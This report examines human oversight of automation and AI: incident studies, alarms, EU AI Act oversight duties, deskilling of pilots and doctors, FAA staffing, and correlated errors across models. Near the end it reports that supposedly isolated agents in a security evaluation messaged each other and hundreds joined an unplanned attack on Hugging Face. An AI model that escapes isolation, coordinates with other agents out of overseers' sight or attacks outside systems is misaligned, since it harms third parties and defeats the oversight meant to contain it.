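Software companies depend on this kind of supervision. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, searched the VOID, a public collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports, for terms such as "load balancer" and "self-healing". The search found 459 reports, and closer reading left 189 in which automation played a part. Sometimes automation had helped cause the incident or hindered the repair, and sometimes it had detected the problem or helped solve it. People had to step in to resolve 75% of the 189 incidents.

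This supports Bainbridge's point that advanced automation still needs skilled people, who get the cases it can't handle. The share of all faults that automation fails to fix is probably much lower than 75%, because companies seldom publish a report when software repairs itself in a few seconds. People did resolve these incidents, so the finding doesn't show that people can't supervise machines.

Faults are much harder for people to catch when the machine masks them. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can camouflage a fault by compensating for it, until the fault is too large to control. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral dive. The pilots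 recovered control seconds before the aircraft would have hit the sea.

Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, calls a machine "strong and wrong" when it has the power to act and does what would be right in the situation its model represents, but the real situation is different. He summarises Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that one automatic system can hide the misbehaviour of another or push the aircraft into a state that is even harder to recover from. Links between systems can also turn what looks like a backup into a single point of failure. The crew may not know which system is controlling what, because the settings can change without a clear sign.

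Rayo and colleagues chose events in which something had gone wrong, so their findings don't show how common such behaviour is. They do show that a modern crew watches several machines that also monitor and correct one another, so "watch the machine" is a misleading description of the job.

Adding alarms can make supervision worse. Suppose a plant has a serious fault in one hour out of 10,000. Its alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off by mistake in 1% of normal hours. In 10,000 hours it will produce about a hundred false alarms and one real one. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about 99% of the time. According to Strauch, people who get too many false alarms sometimes silence them, and investigators blamed this for a 1987 train crash that killed 16 people.

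Operators can misinterpret even a correct alarm. When an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms went off almost at once in the control room in Alberta. The operators thought that gravity had caused a gap in the flow, which they would normally close by raising the pressure. They restarted the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and pushed more oil out through the break. Their supervisors accepted the explanation. They learned what had happened after 17 hours, when an employee at the site told them. By then, more than 800,000 gallons had leaked.

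Members of the public get much less training than pipeline operators or pilots. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on ordinary drivers as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

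### Does the law ask for something people can do?

The European Union's AI Act makes human supervision a legal duty. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

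- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of trouble
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

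The duty to make people aware of automation bias resembles a remedy that Skitka had already tried. In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must check them, and some that people tend to rely too much on such aids and how to avoid it. The last group followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for students with the ordinary training. That is a useful reduction of about a third, but it still left them following over 40% of the wrong instructions. Learning about the bias had no effect on omission errors. Ordering students to check, or adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, did not significantly reduce either kind of error.

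For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. The separation matters because a second checker adds little protection if the same thing misleads both. Students in Skitka's second experiment missed 31% of unannounced events on average. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but pairs did no better than individuals. They sat at the same screen with the same aid, and the second student also had multiplication problems to solve.

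Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that, on the available evidence, people can't provide the oversight that most of these policies require. He also argues that the policies may therefore do harm. An agency can justify a faulty or controversial system by pointing to the human overseer, and when the system goes wrong, the blame can shift from whoever chose it to whoever failed to correct it.

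The British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues discuss, shows how people can be blamed for a machine's errors. A faulty accounting system reported missing money at local branches, and 736 people who ran them were wrongly prosecuted. Managers and courts found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty. No AI was involved, and many people could have questioned the figures.

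Before agencies deploy an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. Article 14 is weaker because it requires a design that makes effective oversight possible but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier could provide clear displays, a training course and a stop button without finding out whether people notice errors.

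Still, Green's case is strongest for decisions about individuals, such as whom to release on bail, where officials may never learn whether they were right. A grid operator finds out much sooner. Oversight also has purposes other than catching each error. To stop departures in November 2026, American controllers needed to see that their radar was unreliable and to have the authority to act, but they did not need to know which router was faulty. A law that guarantees operators can see when a system is unreliable and have the authority to stop is worth having, provided nobody takes it as proof that the system's individual decisions are sound.

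### How oversight can improve

Researchers disagree about how much training can achieve. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's experiment suggests that they can reduce part of it, which is consistent with the review's conclusion. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead, because it makes every missed error look like misplaced trust and leads organisations to prescribe training for problems that have other causes. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go further and apply Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies. They think training, procedures and design can increase the problem they are meant to reduce.

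People may supervise automation better if they feel responsible. In the study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, which suggests that an organisation gains little by requiring a signature on a form. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

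Some experimental evidence suggests that better screen design can help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation of the AI's advice did. Woods also reports a study in which an AI's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machine. But people in the 2021 experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction might reject those designs.

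Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should "fail obviously", which would have helped in Akron and aboard the 747. She also suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a speed and by a method that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. That advice is sound, but it slows the machine down, and organisations usually buy the machine for its speed.

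Another approach is to give people more errors to find. The participants with the changing routine in 1993 stayed more alert, but making a machine less reliable on purpose would be unwise, and Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would destroy trust in it. Harmless tests are a better option. Airport security adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, which keeps the screeners in practice and measures how many they miss. A power company could run similar tests on a copy of its control system.

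Organisations can also get different results from similar machines. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. They judge that the Army's training and rules favoured trust in the machine, while the Navy's favoured human judgement. They consider automation bias manageable, but concede that both approaches have led to mishaps and that keeping a person involved cannot prevent every accident.

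Oversight is more promising when it looks for patterns rather than single errors. Suppose software makes 10,000 delivery decisions a day, and an inspector checks 50 of them at random. She catches 59% of the errors she looks at, the same rate at which Skitka's students caught unannounced events. If one of the 10,000 decisions is disastrous, she has a 0.3% chance of catching it. But if a fault corrupts a tenth of the decisions, she has a 95% chance of catching at least one that day. An imperfect inspector can therefore detect a widespread failure quite reliably, unless it is a kind she always overlooks.

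If shops hold two days of food, people can take a day to catch an error in the supply, but a power grid can fail in seconds. Bainbridge thought people could shut down a process by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, they could gain time with a few heavily practised responses. For failures within seconds, she saw no useful role for an operator and called for a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She wrote that nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

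## Do people lose the skills they would need to take over?

Catching a machine's error in time doesn't help much if nobody can do the work without the machine. A trained person's skill can fade, as Bainbridge expected of operators who rarely use the controls. Newcomers who start with the machine may never learn the skill. An organisation can also lose the staff, instructors and records that made manual work possible, even if a few people still remember how to do it.

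Lost skills take very different amounts of time to restore. A dispatcher who is out of practice might need a morning with an old route map, while a new recruit might need months of training. A company that has closed its planning office may have nobody left to train new recruits.

### What pilots forget

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was, doing mental calculations and recognising that something was wrong.

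Airline pilots fly all the time, but computers do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether this has a similar effect by putting 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and taking away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) switched off.

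The pilots could still fly by hand. Without either aid, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival and missed five of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. With the autopilot on, they missed one altitude.

Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to use charts and radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them practised, and only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, but many then lost track of what came next. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

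Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and secretly turned off the warnings that would normally alert pilots to the failures. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. Twelve still followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit worked. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

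The experiment tested each pilot once, so it can't show whether the same people would have done better before they relied on automation. During the last failure, the cockpit had no reliable airspeed reading, so even a well-practised crew might have failed. The copilot worked for the experimenters and did not point out mistakes, though a real copilot would have. Still, the results match those from 1971, when the researchers knew that their pilots had started out proficient, so fading skills are a likely explanation.

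Dispatchers and grid operators mostly keep track of what is where, decide what comes next and work out what has gone wrong. They do very little with their hands. If their skills fade the way pilots' skills do, the ones they need to take over will fade fastest.

Practice doesn't necessarily prevent this loss of skill. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument failures did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills by closely following what the computer does, but the evidence is a correlation in a small group. They also doubt how well people can stay focused on a machine that rarely fails.

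### Doctors after three months with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed on real patients at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor could use it.

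Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations without AI. In the three months or so before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though given the statistical uncertainty the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

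The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Workload is harder to rule out. The study includes 1,382 examinations from the later period, with and without AI, and 795 from the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

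The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and doctors found eight cancers in the later period, compared with six in the earlier one. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring, but they show no sign that doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths.

Three months is also a very short time for doctors to forget a skill when they have 27.6 years of experience on average and have each done more than 2,000 of these examinations. If AI did cause the fall, they may have got used to waiting for the machine to mark something and stopped searching as hard. That would be a problem when the machine is off, but a habit may be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

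Other evidence suggests that people do not lose their skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study "a reassuring signal" about the same kind of AI.

Even if the Polish result is entirely due to AI, patients could still gain overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose AI raises the rate by 8.1 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off. Doctors then find adenomas in more patients overall if the system is on for more than 43% of examinations. If a hospital's system works on 99% of days, its doctors would do much better overall than they did before AI, but worse on the remaining 1% of days.

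### Skills that newcomers never learn

The pilots and the Polish doctors had learned to work without the machine before they relied on it. Someone who has only ever worked with the machine never had those skills to lose. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce initial training in manual flying.

Two randomised experiments tested what happens when people learn with AI from the start. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom practised mathematics with a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. Other students had a version that gave teacher-designed hints and avoided handing over the answer. They did even better in practice, and about as well in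 the exam as those who had practised without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. The AI group finished only slightly sooner, and the difference could easily have been chance. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs when the assistant gets something wrong.

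Because these experiments assigned AI access at random, they are better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. But both were short, and neither measured what someone knows after five years in a job. A programmer who learns less about one library may use the time she saves to learn something else. How people use the assistant also seems to matter, since programmers who asked it to explain concepts scored better than those who had it write everything. But the programmers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

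### What an organisation loses

A few people who still have a skill may not be enough to run a service, as in the British flight-plan failure of 2023. The number of trained people matters as well as how much each one remembers.

American air traffic control looks like a case of machines replacing the people who could take over from them. In May 2026 the FAA cut its target for fully certified controllers by about 2,000. The agency said technology and better scheduling would let it manage with fewer people, according to The Star's *FAA cuts air traffic controller staffing target* (2026).

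The FAA's own documents confirm the figures but give a more technical reason. The agency cut its target from 14,633 controllers in the *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025–2028* to 12,563 in the *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026–2028*, a drop of 14%. It attributes the change to lowering its "availability factor" from 2.14 to 1.87. This factor is roughly the number of controllers it must employ for each one it needs on duty, after allowing for leave, training and other work. If the target is proportional to this factor, the lower value explains about nine-tenths of the cut.

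So the FAA's reason for cutting the target was not that software had taken over controllers' work. The FAA expects better scheduling to raise the time controllers spend directing traffic from about four to five hours per eight-hour shift. But it says it has no automated scheduling tools yet, and local managers still draw up the schedules by hand.

The old target came from a model that the FAA had developed with the controllers' union. Congress ordered a review, the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), in which an expert committee preferred the FAA's traditional model. The committee thought the joint model probably overestimated the time controllers need for training and other duties besides directing traffic. It also warned that the traditional model may underestimate that time, and could not determine whether either model was accurate. The union,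 NATCA, called the traditional approach "the root cause of the staffing crisis" in *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025). The union has an interest in a high target, and the FAA, which is under pressure over the shortage, has an interest in a low one.

The FAA's new target makes its controller shortage look much smaller. The earlier plan counted certified controllers together with those retraining at a new facility. By that count, the FAA was 2,950 people short of its target in September 2024. A year later, it had only 11 more of these controllers but was 869 short of the new target.

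The FAA isn't shrinking its workforce, despite its lower staffing target. It hired a record 2,235 controller trainees in the 2026 fiscal year, according to AVweb's *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*. In *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?* (Tuquero, 2026), Michael McCormick, who helped develop the joint model, says the agency needs to hire more than 2,000 a year for at least three years under either model.

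The time it takes to replace controllers is more useful evidence for the fragility claim. The National Academies estimated that, without further improvements, new recruits would need an average of at least 4.8 years from job offer to full certification at the centres that handle aircraft between airports, and 5.5 years at the largest airport facilities. Many recruits never reach certification. In 2026 the FAA expected 743 people to fail or leave its academy, about a third as many as it planned to hire that year, and another 208 to drop out during later training.

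The FAA planned a net increase of 489 people in its controller workforce in 2026, including trainees. At that rate, replacing 2,000 lost controllers would take about four years, plus the time to train the last recruits. An emergency programme might be faster, but the losses would also leave fewer controllers to teach the recruits. New controllers learn on the job under a fully certified one, who can't handle a full load of traffic while teaching, so short-staffed facilities often take longer to train people (Georgia Tech, 2025).

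The figures show that if a service let its experts go because machines had taken over their work, it might have to wait years when it needed them again. None of this shows that automation has weakened American controllers' skills. They direct traffic every day, and in November 2026 they landed thousands of aircraft with damaged equipment.

### Fewer failures but worse takeovers

If people get less practice because a machine fails less often, a more reliable machine could leave them with more failures that they can't handle. The expected number is

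unrecovered failures = failures × (1 − share of successful takeovers).

Suppose a city's old planning system fails ten times a year, and the dispatchers successfully take over 99% of the time. That leaves 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 unrecovered failures a year, or one every ten years. A new system fails only once a year, but the dispatchers are out of practice and succeed only 80% of the time. That leaves 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 unrecovered failures a year, or one every five years. The rate of unrecovered failures has doubled even though the new system fails a tenth as often.

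The result depends on whether the failure rate falls by more than the risk of a failed takeover rises. Here, failures became ten times rarer, but a takeover became twenty times as likely to go wrong. The new system would leave fewer unrecovered failures than the old one if the dispatchers succeeded in more than 90% of takeovers, or if it failed less than once every two years. It would also do better if the dispatchers had handled only 90% of the old system's failures, because the old system would then have left one unrecovered failure a year.

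Even a successful takeover causes late deliveries and overtime. If each one costs £1,000, the old system's ten failures cost the city £9,900 a year and the new system's cost £800, excluding unrecovered failures. The old system is cheaper overall only if an unrecovered failure costs more than £91,000, or 91 times as much as a successful takeover. A failure that left the city without food could easily cost that much, but one that only delayed newspapers would not.

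These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured takeover rates well enough to say where real power grids or payment systems fall. A more reliable system also doesn't have to leave dispatchers with less practice. If they rehearsed often enough to take over successfully 95% of the time, the new system would leave 0.05 unrecovered failures a year, half as many as the old one.

### Skills that nobody needs again

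People have lost many skills without coming to harm. Telephone companies once employed operators to connect calls by hand, and no modern phone network could go back to that. If an exchange fails, engineers repair it, so losing the old skill is harmless as long as they can finish before the outage does serious damage.

In most of the failures since 2003, too, people repaired the machine instead of doing its work by hand. For such systems, the most important skill in an emergency is diagnosing and restarting the machine. That skill can fade too, and it is the kind of mental work that the 747 pilots found hard.

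An old skill can become useful again. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. It could do this because the method was in books and some people still knew how to teach it. This suggests that a society can let most people forget a skill, as long as someone keeps enough knowledge to teach it again and there is time to do so.

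Some skills last well with little practice. Casner and colleagues cite Boet and colleagues (2011), who found that people still had a complex medical skill at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. Machines can also speed up training. The FAA cites a 2021 study in which control tower simulators cut the time needed to certify controllers by up to 27%.

People taking over from a machine may also not need everything their predecessors knew, since making a crude delivery plan takes less skill than the hundred dispatchers once had.

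## How does AI change the risk?

Most automated coordination so far has followed rules that programmers wrote. Modern AI systems instead get their behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the system's outputs fit a large set of examples.

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists several ways in which AI differs from other computing. Its behaviour can be hard to predict, organisations use it in many different sectors, and a few models dominate the market. The paper reviews research on environmental harm, but all three differences also affect how likely machines are to fail in many places at once. So does the spread of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

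### Behaviour that nobody wrote

When Britain's flight-plan software failed in 2023, engineers could find the instructions that had made it stop. When a trained model fails, there is usually no single instruction responsible. Its makers can train it on more examples to correct the failure, but this may also change how it handles other cases, so they have to test those again.

AI is also harder to test. Engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional program will handle every possible input correctly, for example that it will never place an aircraft's exit from British airspace before its entry. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, which accepts almost any text. But this is a difference of degree, because nobody had proved it for the British software either.

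AI may also fail by giving a wrong answer instead of stopping. The British software stopped when a flight plan seemed to make no sense, but a trained model usually gives some answer, so it might have produced a plausible route that was wrong. People can take much longer to notice such a mistake than a shutdown. Designers can add a simple program that rejects impossible routes, but it only catches the kinds of mistake they thought of.

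The same flexibility can make a system less brittle. A human dispatcher who saw two waypoints called DVL would know that a flight leaving Britain for Paris would not pass over North Dakota, and a good model might know it too. Language models can also use information that nobody has entered in a database. A model could read about tomorrow's street party in the shopkeeper's email and order more bread. This weakens Hayek's objection to central planning a little further.

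An AI model's ability to handle unusual cases is worth having only if its unnoticed mistakes cost less than it saves. Suppose a delivery company gets 1,000 unusual orders a year. Its old software rejects them all, and staff handle them at a cost of £100 each, or £100,000 in total. A new model handles 95% of them correctly and gets the other 50 wrong without any warning. The company gains if those mistakes cost less than £2,000 each on average. A late crate of apples would probably cost less than that, but a late delivery of oxygen to a hospital probably would not.

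### When everyone uses the same model

People usually worry about monoculture because a single flaw could hit every user at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also do harm when nothing has broken.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the two teams of recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available.

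An example with invented numbers shows the problem. One candidate is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each firm's recruiters rank her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When a ranking misses her, it puts her too far down for either firm to reach. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses recruiters** | 42% | 36% |
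| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 56% | 40% |

Each firm has a better chance of hiring the candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. One of them then hires her 80% of the time. If both had kept their recruiters, one of them would have hired her 84% of the time, because the second team sometimes finds her when the first has missed her. The second firm can't correct the first firm's mistake in this way when both use the same algorithm.

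Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two competing firms can each be better off using the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm with this effect if two general conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings of candidates disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, the firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

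The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. A firm whose rival uses it should keep its own recruiters, because independent opinions are worth more. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. Adopting it at that point gains the firm nothing, but its rival now picks better than human recruiters would and leaves worse candidates behind. Both firms are therefore worse off than if they had both kept their recruiters. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to use it, although both would still do better if neither did.

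The theorem doesn't show that shared algorithms usually do harm. In the example, the trap exists only if the algorithm finds the best candidate between 75% and 84% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better to keep its recruiters, and above it, the shared algorithm beats two independent teams. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

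Hiring is also very different from keeping a city supplied, but some of the same reasoning applies. If two haulage firms use the same route planner, both may send their lorries over the same bridge, whereas a different planner would have sent some of them another way. A limit on the average loss in normal times is less reassuring for a city than for a hiring market, because the main danger to a city is the rare day when the shared planner fails completely.

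### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A city could try to avoid monoculture by using AI models from several companies, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

In one collection, 71 language models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In the other collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

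Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to make more similar mistakes. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the best model from each company may therefore provide less variety than the buyer hopes for.

The questions may partly explain why models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may give the same nearly correct answer. Better models also make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as the fraction of mistakes that are shared rises.

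*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is also unavoidable. If two people independently give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 percentage points.

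The overlap was smaller in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested five models on practical calculations. The correlations between the models' patterns of right and wrong answers ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65.

To see what such a correlation means for safety, suppose that a city uses one model to check another, and each is wrong in 5% of cases. The chance that both are wrong is

p² + r × p × (1 − p),

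where p is the error rate and r is the correlation. With no correlation, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases, so the second model is right in 95% of the cases that the first gets wrong. At a correlation of 0.38, both are wrong in about 2.1% of cases, and the second model is right in 59% of the first one's errors. At 0.65, that falls to 33%. A second model is still worth having, but it gives far less protection than a simple multiplication of the error rates would suggest, as with the two payment networks that shared a supplier.

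Choosing models for variety can also mean accepting worse ones. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real CVs. When all the firms used one model chosen at random, they made the worst hires of any group that relied on AI. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. A city, too, may be better off with a good backup model that shares some of its main model's flaws than with a bad one whose flaws are different.

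All of these measurements come from language models answering questions, and many of the models are now old. The figures are not direct evidence about programs that forecast wind power or air traffic.

### What does AI coordinate today?

AI systems can advise people, make decisions that people carry out, or act by themselves. Advice is the easiest to do without, at least at first.

The FAA's SMART tool combines about 200 streams of data on things like weather, flight schedules and controller staffing to predict where air traffic will build up, and suggests other routes or departure times before aircraft take off. It gives advice, and controllers still keep the aircraft apart. Nelson's *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers* describes three stages of human review: specialists in Washington check the data, the recommendations go through the FAA's national command centre,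 and managers at local facilities can approve or reject them.

SMART's effect so far has been small. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that its first deployment, around Washington, helped reroute about 180 flights and saved ten minutes on each, or 30 hours in total, in a country with more than 44,000 flights a day. If SMART stopped working, some flights would be late, because its purpose, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

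As SMART becomes more useful, the FAA may be less able to manage without it. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says the tool will create room for new airlines, cargo operators and new kinds of aircraft. If airlines fill that room, a failure of SMART would leave the FAA with more flights than it could manage the old way. Controllers could still land the aircraft already in the air, but the FAA might have to cancel many other flights.

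The company that makes SMART is also building the new system that will supply its data, according to the FAA's *Modern Skies* (2026). This should make the two easier to connect. But the command centre will use the same data to manage traffic, so a fault in that data could corrupt both the AI's suggestions and the information people use to check them.

The tool has also spread quickly. At the launch on 21 September 2026, Transportation Secretary Duffy said, "We slow roll this". The FAA announced the extension to all 22 regional centres on 10 November, seven weeks later and three days before the nationwide ground stop. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, notes that members of Congress had raised concerns about testing and oversight. The controllers' union told WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had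 no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. The FAA may still have tested it, but the controllers, who would have to work without SMART during an outage, had little say in how it would fail.

Britain's grid operator forecasts solar power with a machine-learning tool built by the non-profit Open Climate Fix. The tool uses satellite images of clouds to estimate how much solar electricity will reach the grid over the next few hours. Engineers use the forecast as advice when they decide how much other generation to keep ready.

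If a solar forecast is badly wrong, turbine governors and engineers can still balance the grid without the AI, as long as they have enough reserves. An operator with excellent forecasts might save money by holding less in reserve, and a rare bad forecast would then do more damage. AI also makes power and computing more dependent on each other, as Pendleton and colleagues point out.

AI often helps decide whether a card payment goes through. Networks such as Visa and Mastercard use machine learning to estimate in a fraction of a second how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, and a bank's computer can decline it immediately. No person could review every payment that quickly. If the model started to reject good payments everywhere, banks could fall back on simpler rules, such as a spending limit, and accept more fraud until someone fixed the model.

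*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three-quarters of them already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The three largest outside suppliers of models accounted for 44% of those that firms named. AI has advanced a great deal since, so these figures probably understate its use and autonomy today.

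In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned of the danger of relying on a few suppliers. It added that similar models could lead many firms to buy and sell the same assets at once, which could deepen a crash like that of May 2010. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks. The Board's warnings are therefore better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is.

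### Agents that coordinate without a plan

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a company's ordering system. Older automation can also act without human approval, as the programs that emptied Amazon's directory entry in 2025 did. But Amazon's engineers had written out each step those programs could take, while an agent chooses many of its steps itself.

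METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a security evaluation in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had planned for them to work together.

Those agents were doing hacking tasks, so the incident is weak evidence of how agents that order groceries would behave. But it does show that separate agents may fail together. Suppose that 100 ordering agents each make a serious mistake on one day in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than ten agents make one on the same day is less than one in a hundred million. That calculation no longer holds if the agents can pass each other instructions or false information.

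Communication between agents could also help. If a bridge closed, agents working for different shops might swap loads so that every district got some food, without waiting for a central planner. Helbing hoped for something close to this from local control. The effect on the city's safety would depend partly on whether people could see the agents' messages and whether one agent's mistake could spread to the rest.

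### When a model is withdrawn

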